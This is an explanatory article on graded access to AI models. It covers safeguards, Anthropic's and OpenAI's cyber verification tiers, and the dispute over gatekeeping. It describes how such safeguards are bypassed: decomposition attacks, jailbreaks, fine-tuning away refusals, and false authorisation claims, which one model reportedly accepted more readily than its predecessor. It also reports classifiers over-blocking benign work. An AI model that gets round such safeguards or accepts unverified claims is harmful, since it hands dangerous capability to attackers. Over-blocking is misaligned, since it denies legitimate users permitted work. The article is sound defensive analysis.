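# Serving Public and Authorised Users from One Set of AI Model Weights

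## What graded access is and why developers want it

Graded access means giving different users of an AI system access to different abilities. The general public gets a basic level, and people and organisations the developer has approved get more. Each level is called an access tier. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, want graded access because some abilities are dual-use, meaning they are useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) opens with the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise.

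A vaccine designer needs to know which parts of a virus antibodies bind to, because a vaccine has to present those parts to the immune system. Someone who wants a virus to evade the immune system needs the same information, and both could ask for it in identical words. Whether the answer does harm depends on who asked and what they intend to do with it, and neither can be determined from the text of the question.

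Suppose the provider has to pick one rule for everybody. If the model refuses, the vaccine designer loses a useful answer, which Wybitul calls an over-refusal. If it answers, the attacker gets help, which is an under-refusal. One under-refusal can lead to much more harm than the answer could cause on its own. A well-guarded model will refuse a request to modify a virus so that it avoids immune detection, but in what researchers call a decomposition attack, an attacker can break that request into mundane questions, including the one about surface proteins, and combine the answers.

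Existing models try to guess the asker's purpose from the wording of the request and the earlier conversation, but the user supplies this evidence and can falsely claim, for example, to work at a vaccine institute. Wybitul therefore proposes requiring evidence from outside the conversation, such as an identity check, an institutional affiliation or a government certificate. The system would refuse grey-zone requests by default and open each category to users with the required evidence. In the worked example for pathogen biology, basic knowledge stays available to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR require an identity check, and the question about viral surface proteins requires a biosafety certification.

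How good is the argument? It is strongest on over-refusals. A provider can ask for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, so a legitimate user either gets the refusal they would have had anyway or takes the new option of proving who they are. Nobody honest is worse off. (Safety is another matter: an impostor who passes the check gets something that the old rule denied to everyone, so the checks have to be good.)

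Preventing under-refusals burdens users more, because it restricts answers that people can get freely today. An undergraduate revising for an immunology exam, for example, does not have a biosafety certificate. Wybitul argues that the burden would be small, estimating from a dataset of a million anonymised Claude conversations that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would slow down only 0.85% of queries. But that is an average across Claude's free and Pro users. For working virologists, whom the scheme is supposed to help, the share could be most of the day's questions.

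A credential identifies a user and leaves a trail to follow if something goes wrong, but it is weak evidence of what the user intends. Wybitul presents the framework as a high-level proposal, without experiments, and concedes that it could expose users to surveillance and shut out researchers in countries that lack the right certificates. The title therefore overstates what the paper delivers. Still, the paper is right that content alone cannot settle grey-zone cases, and that a provider that wants to do better than one rule for everybody has to know something about the user.

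### Four reasons for having tiers

Preventing misuse is the clearest reason. Anthropic, which develops Claude, judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that their underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. A company that believes this about its model has an obvious motive to keep part of it from the general public.

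Keeping it from everybody, though, would hurt the people who protect others, most clearly those who work in security. To be sure it has fixed a flaw, a security team often needs to check whether an attack on that flaw still works, so somebody has to write the attack. The benefit may be large. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), organisations with special access to Anthropic's Mythos models found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July 2026. That is Anthropic's count, and it doesn't show how many of the flaws older tools would have found anyway.

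Ordinary customers get much less access, because Anthropic's generally available models have safeguards that block most cyber work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the German-language security blogger van de Meer reports that an automatic check labelled his work as cyber in the middle of a programming session. The model he was using broke off its answer, and a weaker one took over. He applied for verified access the same day. He points out that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and web search results, so material the user never typed can trigger them.

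*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that removing a dual-use ability from a model for all users could make the model useless to legitimate researchers. The paper suggests serving one model with the ability to people who have passed a review and another without it to everyone else.

Some reasons for tiers are unrelated to danger. A developer may hold private or licensed data that it can let only some customers use. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, include knowledge from such data among the things a restricted tier might contain. For example, a firm might want its own engineers to have a model that knows its internal code, and outside customers to have the same model without that knowledge. Access then depends on whether a user has paid or has clearance, rather than on their intentions. Leaking even a single fact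 may breach a contract.

Another reason is that some customers, such as hospitals and banks, have to run the model on their own machines because they may be unable to send confidential records to an outside company. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by an agency of the US Department of Commerce, lists this as a benefit of models that anyone can download. It also notes that a developer that gives a model away can no longer see what people do with it or take it back. Customers who need privacy don't want to be monitored. This conflicts with the first reason, because much of what providers now do to prevent misuse depends on monitoring how customers use the model.

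### What a developer can change

A model's abilities are in its weights (also called parameters), a very large collection of numbers that determine what output the model produces for a given input. The developer starts with a network that can do nothing useful, runs it on an enormous quantity of text, and has a program adjust the weights a little at a time to improve the network's predictions. This first, expensive stage is called pretraining.

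If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, the model is called a hosted model, and users see only their own inputs and the model's outputs. In an open-weight release, the developer instead publishes the weights, and anyone can run, inspect and further train them.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. It takes far less computing power than pretraining, and it can add knowledge, change a model's manner or undo an earlier round of fine-tuning. Saving the result gives a model variant, a second full copy with somewhat different weights. Another method takes fewer computing resources. It leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, that the developer adds on top. The best-known kind is LoRA. Many adapters can share one base model, but Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) caution in *Modular Pretraining Enables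 Access Control* that an adapter may be too small to hold everything that pretraining on a subject would teach.

Developers can hold back an ability in several ways. Refusal training fine-tunes the model on examples in which it declines certain requests. A safeguard classifier screens requests or answers and can block them. It is either an auxiliary model or a simpler detector attached to the main model's internal activity. Data filtering leaves chosen material, such as papers on virology, out of the pretraining text so that the model never learns it.

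Refusal training and classifiers suppress an answer, while data filtering keeps the model from learning the knowledge behind it. A user who asks about a dangerous virus may get nothing useful in either case, but the two approaches behave very differently when someone tries to get around them.

Safeguards can completely hide what a model is able to do. Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5.5 on ten challenges in planning and carrying out multistage cyber operations, with five attempts at each. According to Help Net Security, the public safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. The safeguards for approved defenders blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. Those blocks were not a failure of the tier, since Anthropic reserves simulated attacks for the levels above it. The safeguards for approved attack-simulation teams blocked none, and the model completed 34.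 Somebody who had seen only the public results might have concluded that the model could not do this sort of work, when only the safeguards were preventing it.

An attacker has to teach a filtered model the missing subject, because the model has no blocked knowledge to unlock. Roland and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models on a fixed sample of the missing material, about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and measuring how much ability the models recovered. They say the sample represents an attacker of limited means. With much more data or computing power, even a filtered model should recover part of what it lacks. A filtered model therefore lacks the ability only to a degree, and filtering helps the developer by increasing the data or computing power an attacker needs.

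Unlearning, in which the developer trains a finished model to erase a subject from it, falls in between. The model then does badly on questions about the subject, but fine-tuning it on a few examples can quickly restore the knowledge, which suggests that much of it was still there.

Suppression can still be a reasonable choice, because a developer can change a classifier without retraining the model and can apply it to some users and not others. Filtering the training data sets the model's limits before anyone uses it, and those limits apply to vaccine designers as well as attackers. The developer then needs another way to give approved users the capabilities that the public lacks.

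### Four arrangements, from separate models to one shared file

Here, "one set of weights" means a single stored collection of learned numbers that serves every tier. The tiers differ in other ways, such as the screening around the model or which parts of it are switched on. Developers and researchers have proposed arrangements that share the weights to very different degrees.

At one extreme, the developer trains a separate model for each tier. Roland and colleagues call this a gold standard, because the public model can be trained on filtered data and never contain the restricted capability. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (October 2026) instead proposes giving learners and the general public a small model, as open as possible, that is too weak to be very dangerous. A small model is weaker at everything, whereas a filtered one should be weaker mainly in the filtered subject.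 But filtering is expensive, because every combination of abilities needs its own training run.

A developer can also make variants of a common base, pretraining once and then creating a copy or an adapter for each tier. In the version that Roland and colleagues describe, the developer trains the base on filtered data and then adds one restricted subject to each branch. OpenAI has used variants for another purpose. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that the company trained GPT‑5.5‑Cyber mainly to be more permissive on security tasks, and did not intend it to be much more capable than the ordinary GPT‑5.5. The public model already has most of the ability but refuses more requests to use it, so having two sets of weights does not guarantee that the public one lacks the restricted ability.

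The third arrangement is one hosted model with different safeguards for different users. Anthropic, for example, describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of them for vetted users. OpenAI does something similar with GPT‑5.5, which it offers alongside a special variant, GPT‑5.5‑Cyber. When a user with default access asked GPT‑5.5 for a working demonstration of an attack on a published flaw in web software, the system flagged the request or offered harmless alternatives. For a vetted defender, the model wrote the attack, a vulnerable server to try it on and the instructions. It refused to run the attack against a live outside address even for the vetted defender, and only GPT‑5.5‑Cyber did so. OpenAI chose these examples, so they show how it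 intends the access levels to work but not how reliably they work.

In the most extreme form of graded access, developers release one file that contains several tiers. Everyone downloads the same weights, and authorised users also receive a secret key that rearranges a small part of them to unlock more capabilities. El Feghali and colleagues have built such models, but only with 180 million and 650 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have, and with harmless stand-ins for the restricted capabilities. Nobody has shown that the idea works for real virology or cyber attacks.

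Some designs don't fit neatly into one of these categories. An adapter shares the base weights but adds some of its own. Roland and colleagues propose putting restricted knowledge into removable modules during pretraining. After a single training run, a provider could switch modules on and off for different users, or a developer could delete one before releasing the rest.

### Whom a tier may have to withstand

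The weakest attacker is an outsider who can only send requests, and all four arrangements face this person. Such an attacker can reword requests, invent credentials, split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces, or use jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. These methods achieve little against a public model trained on filtered data, because it has little harmful ability to draw out. A single hosted model with adjustable safeguards is much harder to defend. Every conversation runs on a model with the full ability, so the defence depends entirely on refusals and screening that have to stop attackers without blocking everyone else. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes making safeguards both strong and precise enough as a major challenge. The company's September system card accepts that the classifiers on Fable 5.1 will continue to block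 some harmless work in exchange for a wider safety margin.

Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model through its API. This gives customers one of the abilities they would have if they held the weights, and NTIA names it as another way to get around safeguards.

An outsider who holds the weights is a far more serious opponent. This person can skip the developer's classifiers, remove refusals by fine-tuning, and pass the altered model on to others, with no monitoring and no limit on attempts. An openly released file with several tiers has to withstand this attacker by design, which is very hard because the attacker has every weight the authorised user has and lacks only the key. Separate models and variants face the same attacker whenever the developer releases the weights of the public version. That version resists well if it never learned the restricted material, but poorly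 if it only learned to refuse. A hosted model is exposed to this attacker only if someone steals the weights, but the thief then has every tier, because a single set of weights serves them all.

The remaining risk is that an authorised user passes access on, whether for money or through carelessness with a password. Every arrangement faces this risk, and better training of the model does not remove it, because the system is doing what it should for a user with permission. The severity depends on how much gets out and whether the developer can stop it. With a hosted model, the leak consists of a borrowed account or copied answers, and the provider can close the account but cannot take back answers that have already been copied. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the company's current rules for verified security users, which reflect this concern. They cap the number of people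 in the upper tiers, forbid participants to serve customers without separate approval, and let the company withdraw access at any time.

Authorised users who receive weights to run themselves, whether a fuller model or an adapter, can pass the capability on to others. A secret key for a released file is riskier still. El Feghali and colleagues count it as an advantage that their key is orders of magnitude smaller than an adapter. This makes the key easier to distribute, but also easy to forward. Their method offers some resistance when an attacker has only part of the key. However, if one user shares the whole key, others can use it to unlock that tier in any downloaded copy of the file, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

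## Setting the tiers and admitting users

The provider of a hosted model can admit users on imperfect evidence because it can close an account if the admission proves to be a mistake. It still has to decide what to withhold from the public, how finely to divide what it withholds, what to ask of applicants and when to remove a user. Anthropic and OpenAI both run admission programmes for cybersecurity. The published rules of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which the company expanded on 6 October 2026, cover each of these decisions in some detail.

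### Which capabilities to restrict

Anthropic began by restricting a whole model. Its April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), described Claude Mythos Preview, a new model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It found, for example, a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Anthropic decided against a general release and gave the model to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic later said in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the aim was to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had similar models.

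Withholding a whole model is simple to administer, but it also denies people the model's harmless uses. Anthropic attributes the cyber skills of Mythos Preview to its general strength in coding and reasoning, so everyone outside the programme also went without a better programming assistant. In June the company changed course and announced a public model of the same class, Claude Fable 5. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), Fable 5 blocked some high-risk requests in cybersecurity and biology and passed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This approach required Anthropic to define which requests were high-risk.

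Anthropic now restricts access by task. Anybody may use the public models to review code, patch known problems, sort through security alerts and look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. Analysing malicious software or checking that an attack on a flaw works may trigger a block, and Anthropic tells professionals who are blocked to apply for the programme. In every tier, it forbids mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request that states a malicious purpose.

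Under this rule, public users may look for vulnerabilities, the ability that caused the alarm in April, but only in their own code. A model usually has no good way to check who owns the code, so an attacker who copies a company's source code can claim it as their own. The rule makes more sense as a compromise, because ordinary programmers look for flaws in their own work all the time and blocking them would disrupt a great deal of legitimate work.

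*Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed a similar sorting, called "differential access", to give defenders an advantage in cybersecurity. Developers would promote access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones and deny access to the most dangerous by default. Even the strictest option, which Project Glasswing came close to, would give some defenders early access so they could prepare for attackers who will eventually have the same tools.

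A developer can also restrict the form in which users receive a capability. Anthropic argues that direct access to a model carries the greatest risk, because someone can steer the model towards harm, and that a user who can receive only a patch or an alert is much less dangerous. Since August, business customers on its Enterprise plans have been able to run Mythos 5 inside a product called Claude Security. It scans their code and reports each flaw with a category, a severity rating and a suggested fix, but gives them no way to ask Mythos for an attack. Two days after expanding the verification programme, Anthropic (2026) launched a similar free scanning service for open-source projects.

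The argument works well for routine defence. A fixed product also removes much of the need to judge the user, although a list of unpatched flaws is useful to an attacker if the code belongs to someone else. People who investigate something unexpected, such as a strange program on a hospital's network, get less from a fixed product. They need to ask their own questions, so the developer needs tiers for them.

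### How many tiers to have

Before October, Anthropic ran two programmes. CNA reported that Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to the Mythos models, while the original verification programme reduced the safeguards on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams. Anthropic has now merged them into one programme with three tiers, which include the same models but have different safeguards.

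Two terms help in reading the rules. An exploit is a working attack on a particular flaw, and a penetration test is an attack on a system with its owner's permission, carried out to find weaknesses. A red team is a group that does this kind of work, often by imitating a real adversary. By early December 2026 the tiers looked like this:

| Tier | Work it permits | Who may apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
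|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking and validating vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations; individual access covers one person | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, simulated attacks, development of exploits and offensive tools | Organisations only | Up to 75 | Two weeks, with delays from high demand |
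| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations only | Up to 25 | None |

The reason for having three tiers is that a single level above the public one would force Anthropic either to trust every successful applicant with exploit development or to deny it to all of them. Trusting them all would require slow checks on thousands of people who only want to analyse malware, while denying it to all would exclude the firms whose business is testing defences. Separate tiers let the company apply lighter checks to applicants who want less access.

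The drawback of tiers is that somebody has to sort security work into them, and the categories overlap. Defense Access covers validating a vulnerability, while exploit development requires Red Team Access, but validating a vulnerability usually means building at least a crude exploit. Anthropic warns that approved users may still meet refusals and blocks on work their tier allows. It attributes these to safeguards it is still refining, but some would probably remain even with perfect classifiers, because the boundary between the tiers is unclear.

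Specialized Access, the highest tier, is for teams that have permission to attack systems such as power grids. Help Net Security's other examples are flight operating systems, telecom networks, interbank transfers and government administrative networks. An electricity company that wants to protect its own network will usually need only Defense Access. Red Team Access still blocks actions in real time if they could cause physical harm or widespread disruption, such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems.

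According to Anthropic, the programme adjusts only the cyber safeguards, so an approved penetration tester who asks about viral surface proteins meets the same biology safeguards as before. Keeping the fields apart is sensible, since skill in one is no evidence of a person's reasons for asking about the other. A developer also could not simply copy the cyber rules into biology. A penetration tester can get permission from the owner of the system under attack, which resolves much of the question of whether the work is legitimate. A virologist has no such owner to ask and would have to rely on evidence about the laboratory and its oversight, such as the biosafety certification that Wybitul suggests.

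### What an applicant has to show

For Defense Access, an individual presents a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation also gives its legal name, address and business registration number. Both describe their security work and accept the programme's terms. When Anthropic launched the tiers, it said it was looking for individual researchers with a record of reported vulnerabilities, as CNA and Help Net Security both noted. The preparation list for this tier does not include proof of such a record, though it would presumably strengthen the description of the work.

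Red Team Access requires much more. A company with its own red team must prove that it runs a real security programme, using a recognised security certificate, the cybersecurity section of its annual report, or a scheme that has for at least twelve months paid outsiders to report flaws. It must also name the team and its leader, give the team's approximate size, and confirm that someone with authority over each target approves every test in advance. It must show some sign of competence too, such as testers' professional certificates, published research or a redacted report from an earlier test.

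A specialist testing firm has an easier route because it needs to prepare only one proof in its own name, such as an accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws. Smaller firms without such proof can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about their services, two certified testers, and a client reference or redacted document from the past twelve months. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check with the issuer, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually won't be enough.

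This evidence shows fairly well who the applicant is and whether they have done security work before, but like any credential it is weak evidence of intent. The most relevant fact is whether a system's owner agreed to a particular test, and for that Anthropic has only a general confirmation from the applicant. The company doesn't ask for signed permission before each test, a step that would be slow and would reveal a good deal about the testers' clients.

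OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026 and also relies on identity checks. OpenAI's stated principles favour clear, objective criteria over arbitrary decisions about whose work is legitimate. An identity check is quick and about as objective as a criterion can be, but it is a weaker filter than a review of someone's professional record, because most people who might misuse a model have a valid passport. Anthropic's long lists for Red Team Access exclude more of these people, but also more honest applicants.

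Anthropic can refuse even a truthful applicant on some grounds. It considers whether someone might divert the capability to another use, and whether the laws where an organisation operates could force the organisation to hand over access. It also takes more care with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because it sees a higher risk that they will pass the capability on. These grounds address a weakness of identity checks, which cover the person using the model but not the people who receive the results.

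Applicants for Specialized Access must show that they have authority to test critical systems and explain what they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each applicant in depth together with the US government. Anthropic says it is working with the government to make more organisations eligible, in the US and abroad. A power-grid tester outside the US therefore depends partly on the US government for admission.

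In October the company aimed to answer any application within seven business days. By December it had separate targets and was behind on Red Team reviews because of high demand. An applicant who asks for a higher tier but qualifies for a lower one receives the lower one in the meantime. This makes slow reviews less of a problem for companies that mainly do defensive work, but a testing firm with only Defense Access may still be unable to do its main job. Applicants who fail can apply again after seven days, ideally with better evidence.

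### Conditions that follow admission

An account that can do more than others is worth stealing. A password alone protects it poorly, because the owner can be tricked into typing it on a fake website. All three tiers therefore require multi-factor authentication, in which the user proves their identity in a second way. For the upper two tiers, the method must also resist phishing, meaning that a fake website cannot capture anything it could reuse. Defense Access has until 15 December 2026 to meet the same standard. OpenAI has required individual members to use hardware-backed passkeys since 1 September 2026. With a passkey, the device proves that it holds a secret without revealing it, so the user has nothing to type or give away.

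Software that calls a model has no person present to log in, so it traditionally sends an API key, a long string that acts as a password. Anyone who finds the key in a leaked file can use it. Keys for Defense Access expire after at most seven days, and from 15 December the tier does not accept them at all. In Claude Console, Anthropic's site for developers, the upper tiers already require API keys to be turned off. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes the replacement, in which the customer's own identity system confirms a program's identity and the program receives a short-lived credential with limited permissions. A thief can still misuse this credential until it expires.

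Organisations in the upper tiers must also state that they run background checks, control the devices their testers use and limit outgoing network connections. Anthropic relies on the customer's statement for some of this because it cannot easily inspect a testing firm's hiring. Anthropic can enforce the login rules itself, and a Console workspace (a separate area for one team or project) stays inactive until it meets them.

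An approved organisation must then decide which of its staff get access. Anthropic advises giving Specialized Access only to the small group whose work is still blocked under Red Team Access, and giving no access to employees who do no security work. In the upper tiers, an organisation can add only members of the team it named in its application, and in Console every administrator uses up a seat. On the cheaper Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user in the organisation, and nobody can switch it off for particular departments, such as accounts. This suits a small security firm, but a small company with one security specialist has to give everyone else access too.

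Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems by default. Security companies that protect other people's systems need separate permission for each service they sell. In October Anthropic accepted applications only for managed services, in which the security company's staff operate the model and the customer receives a finished report or patch. By December it also accepted some defensive products that customers use directly, as long as the customers could not instruct the model or see its raw output. It did not yet accept products that let customers write their own prompts, which would give people Anthropic had never vetted access to the tier.

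### Keeping records for monitoring

The condition that causes the most trouble is data retention. Anthropic keeps the prompts and answers of programme members so that it can look for misuse, and by default the programme requires that people can review what automatic systems have flagged. The French trade magazine LeMagIT describes the bargain in *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) as closer surveillance in exchange for models without their filters. ("Without" is too strong, since every tier keeps some blocks.)

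The exchange makes sense because approved testers receive dangerous answers that the classifier would block for public users, so the provider has more to investigate afterwards. If a tester breaks the promise to attack only authorised systems, the provider may only be able to find out from the records.

But many customers insist on zero data retention, under which the provider does not store their prompts and answers after processing them. Security teams have unusually strong reasons to want it. The record of a successful penetration test shows how to break into the client's systems, and a thief who gained access to a provider's stored records could learn how to break into many clients' systems at once. The organisations with the most sensitive systems, whose defenders the programme is most intended to help, are therefore likely to object most to having their data stored.

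At first, Anthropic's April application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero retention. The coding tool Cursor, which offers Claude models, explains in *Cyber Safeguards* that zero retention is off for requests to cyber-verified models under Anthropic's policy. A programmer who chose Cursor partly for its privacy settings has to give up zero retention for this work.

Anthropic has since made an exception for organisations already exempt from retention for its Fable or Mythos models, which can keep zero retention inside the verification programme. Everyone else is waiting for an arrangement that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* describes it as combining privacy with misuse detection. The company was introducing it in phases in autumn 2026, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists it separately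 from the older form of zero retention.

Storing the conversations with the customer would address the fear of one large collection of secrets at the provider. A record would still exist, though, and a court or a burglar could go to the customer for it. Detection also needs some process that examines the conversations, wherever they are stored. The arrangement seems a reasonable compromise for large companies with their own cloud infrastructure and staff to run it, but it offers less to a single researcher.

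A cloud provider's technology can cause the same problem. Amazon's Bedrock service, through which many companies use Claude, does not yet support human review of flagged conversations, so Anthropic admits Bedrock customers only if they have a retention exemption. A company without an exemption cannot join through Bedrock, even if it is willing to let Anthropic keep its data.

### How access ends

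Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Serving outside customers without approval is an explicit ground for removal. Narrowing gives the company an option between a warning and expulsion. For example, Anthropic could move a testing firm that goes beyond its permitted work down to Defense Access while it investigates.

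Some suspensions are automatic. If an organisation in one of the upper tiers exceeds its seat limit in Console, all its workspaces lose the programme's access until it is back within the limit. This is a harsh penalty for what may be a clerical error, and it could interrupt a team in the middle of an incident. But it gives administrators a strong reason to remove people who have changed jobs, and job changes are one of the most common reasons old permissions remain in place.

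A government can also cut off everybody's access at once. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic announced the public release of Fable 5, a US government directive suspended access to Mythos 5, although its users had broken no rule. GovConWire's *Anthropic Restores Mythos 5 Access for Select US Organizations After Government Approval* reports that the Department of Commerce later let the company restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, while Fable 5 remained restricted. Anyone who builds a defence around a hosted tier has to plan for losing it through no fault of their own, and a hospital's security team would be unwise to depend on it alone.

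### The dispute over gatekeeping

Axios calls the AI companies kingmakers because they now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Security firms used to compete on talent, data and infrastructure, and now they also compete on access to models. Firms already advertise their admission. Lagonsin (2026), in *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence*, reported in August that the security company ArmorCode had joined the programme and would use its access in research and engineering.

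Critics can point out that the first organisations with Mythos were mostly very large companies, and that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Project Glasswing and its additional participants. Glasswing members now move into Specialized Access without reapproval for the models they already use. An independent researcher can reach only Defense Access, needs a paid plan, and on the Pro plan has to buy Mythos usage separately. Such a researcher may be as good at writing exploits as a bank's red team, and people working alone find many important flaws.

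Anthropic also has a commercial interest. It sells Claude Security, a scanning product that runs on Mythos 5, and also decides which other security companies may build products on the same models. Nothing in its published rules shows that it favours its own product, and a company can have safety reasons to limit what others build. But a rejected competitor would find it hard to tell whether Anthropic had decided for safety or business reasons.

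Supporters of tiers reply that the criteria are public and eligibility is wide. This is largely convincing for Defense Access, which has no default limit on users in an organisation, accepts individuals, and is open to hospitals, small firms and the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source projects. It acknowledges that defenders of infrastructure and open-source software face severe shortages of resources, and a volunteer with no spare time gains little from a higher tier. Anthropic's October scanning service may help maintainers more than admission would, because they can benefit from it without operating a powerful model themselves.

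The reply is weaker for the higher tiers. Red Team Access has published criteria, but Anthropic states that meeting them does not guarantee approval. The criteria also favour applicants with certificates, managed devices and background checks, which established organisations tend to have already. They can therefore suit large companies even if those companies did not write them. Some of this advantage is hard to avoid, because a company with a security department can protect a dangerous account better than a person with one laptop. But a developer could address that security concern by letting individuals qualify with strong logins and a record of responsible work. Excluding all individuals is therefore a choice about administrative effort as well as risk.

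An outside body might make the decisions easier to trust. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent organisation, with members from companies and government, might be ideal for continuing work on large-scale cybersecurity projects, but it did not propose letting such an organisation decide admissions. A body that set common criteria and heard complaints would weaken the kingmaker objection, and applicants would not have to prove the same facts to each developer. But it would need access to sensitive evidence about the applicants and the models, and it might be too slow for models that change every few months.

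The October 2026 proposal to give the public a small model, instead of a gated version of the strongest one, would avoid part of the dispute, because public users would not have to prove anything and no classifier would interrupt them. But someone would still have to decide who gets the powerful systems, and everyone else would have a weaker assistant even for harmless tasks such as legal letters and school lessons. The independent researcher who complains about Defense Access would probably be worse off.

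## Adjusting the safeguards around one hosted model

In the arrangement now in use, a provider's servers treat approved users' requests differently from everyone else's without changing the model. The server looks up the user's tier, sends the request to the same weights that serve the public, and applies the blocking rules for that tier. Anthropic was already letting some users reach models without the usual classifier restrictions in May 2025, before the current programmes began.

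Anthropic's customers assign a tier to a workspace or staff role, and requests from that workspace or role get looser safeguards. OpenAI's programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers above the public one. Blue covers defensive work, and Red adds authorised attacks. According to OpenAI's guide to the programme, developers can choose the tier for each request by filling in a field. If they leave it empty, older models use the highest tier the customer holds, but models since GPT‑6.1 Terra use standard safeguards. The newer default is safer because teams with Red approval also do plenty of work unrelated to attacks, and a program that goes wrong during that work will run under standard safeguards.

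With either company, permission comes from the provider's records, so a user who writes "I am an approved tester" in a prompt changes nothing on the server. This matters because models are poor judges of such claims. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it could not verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

Anthropic's system screens traffic in two stages. First, a small detector called a probe reads the model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes text. The probe checks all traffic and flags whatever looks related to cybersecurity. A second language model, trained as a classifier, then examines the flagged conversations, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block. Anthropic trained this classifier on examples of forbidden exchanges and on attacks that its own automated attackers generated. It gave extra weight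 to long tasks in which the model works with little supervision, since these make widespread abuse possible.

A classifier needs a definition of what to block. After it redeployed Fable 5 in the summer, Anthropic published one that sorts cyber requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as ransomware and sabotage of power or water systems, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual-use work includes penetration testing and writing exploits. Professionals do this every day, and only the context separates it from a crime.
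- Low-risk dual-use work leans towards defence, for example finding flaws that other available tools can already find.
- Benign work includes debugging, installing patches and reading security logs.

Anthropic said it would block the high-risk category on Fable 5 until it had better ways to give access only to people it knew were acting properly. The later tiers provide a way to do this.

Requests near the boundary of a blocked category are hard to sort, so Anthropic deliberately blocks some low-risk and benign ones. It calls the zone where this happens the safety margin. A wider margin catches more harmful requests but also interrupts more honest users. A provider can therefore adjust both the categories it blocks and the width of the margin around them for each tier.

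### One request at each tier

An engineer at a company that makes file-transfer software might give the model the program's source code and ask it to find a flaw that would let an outsider in, confirm the flaw is real, and write a working attack to show how much damage it could do.

She can get the first part without special access, because Fable 5.1 lets users at every level look for vulnerabilities in source code. It may also write an input that triggers the flaw, which Anthropic's policy permits. The classifiers should block the working attack, because that is exploit development.

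If she had only the compiled program, the machine-readable form that customers install, the classifiers should block even the search for a flaw. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code, while attackers often have to work without it. The rule is sensible on average, but it also blocks some defenders. For example, a hospital that wants to check software it bought from a supplier usually has only the compiled version.

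Defense Access allows the second part of the request. The model can help her validate the flaw and judge how serious it is, with fewer interruptions, but the tier still doesn't cover developing a full exploit. Red Team Access also allows the model to write the exploit, if someone with authority over the system has approved the test. Specialized Access would add little for this company, which does not test critical infrastructure.

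The model has the same knowledge in all four cases, but the server lets through different amounts of what the model can write. The published rules don't specify which techniques closed to the public are allowed at the higher levels, though presumably some are. For example, the prohibited category for Fable 5 includes hiding an attack from security software, which a red team imitating a real adversary often has to do. Anthropic's shorter list of activities forbidden in every tier doesn't include it.

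### Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 and the fallback model

Anthropic introduced this arrangement for its strongest models in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same underlying model. Their September successors, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, also share one set of weights. Anthropic treats the two names as interchangeable in tests it ran without the extra production safeguards.

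At launch, Anthropic relaxed Mythos 5.1's biology safeguards for members of its Life Sciences Verification Program and planned to relax the cyber safeguards through the Cyber Verification Program soon afterwards. A vetted biologist and a vetted penetration tester can therefore use the same model with different abilities switched on.

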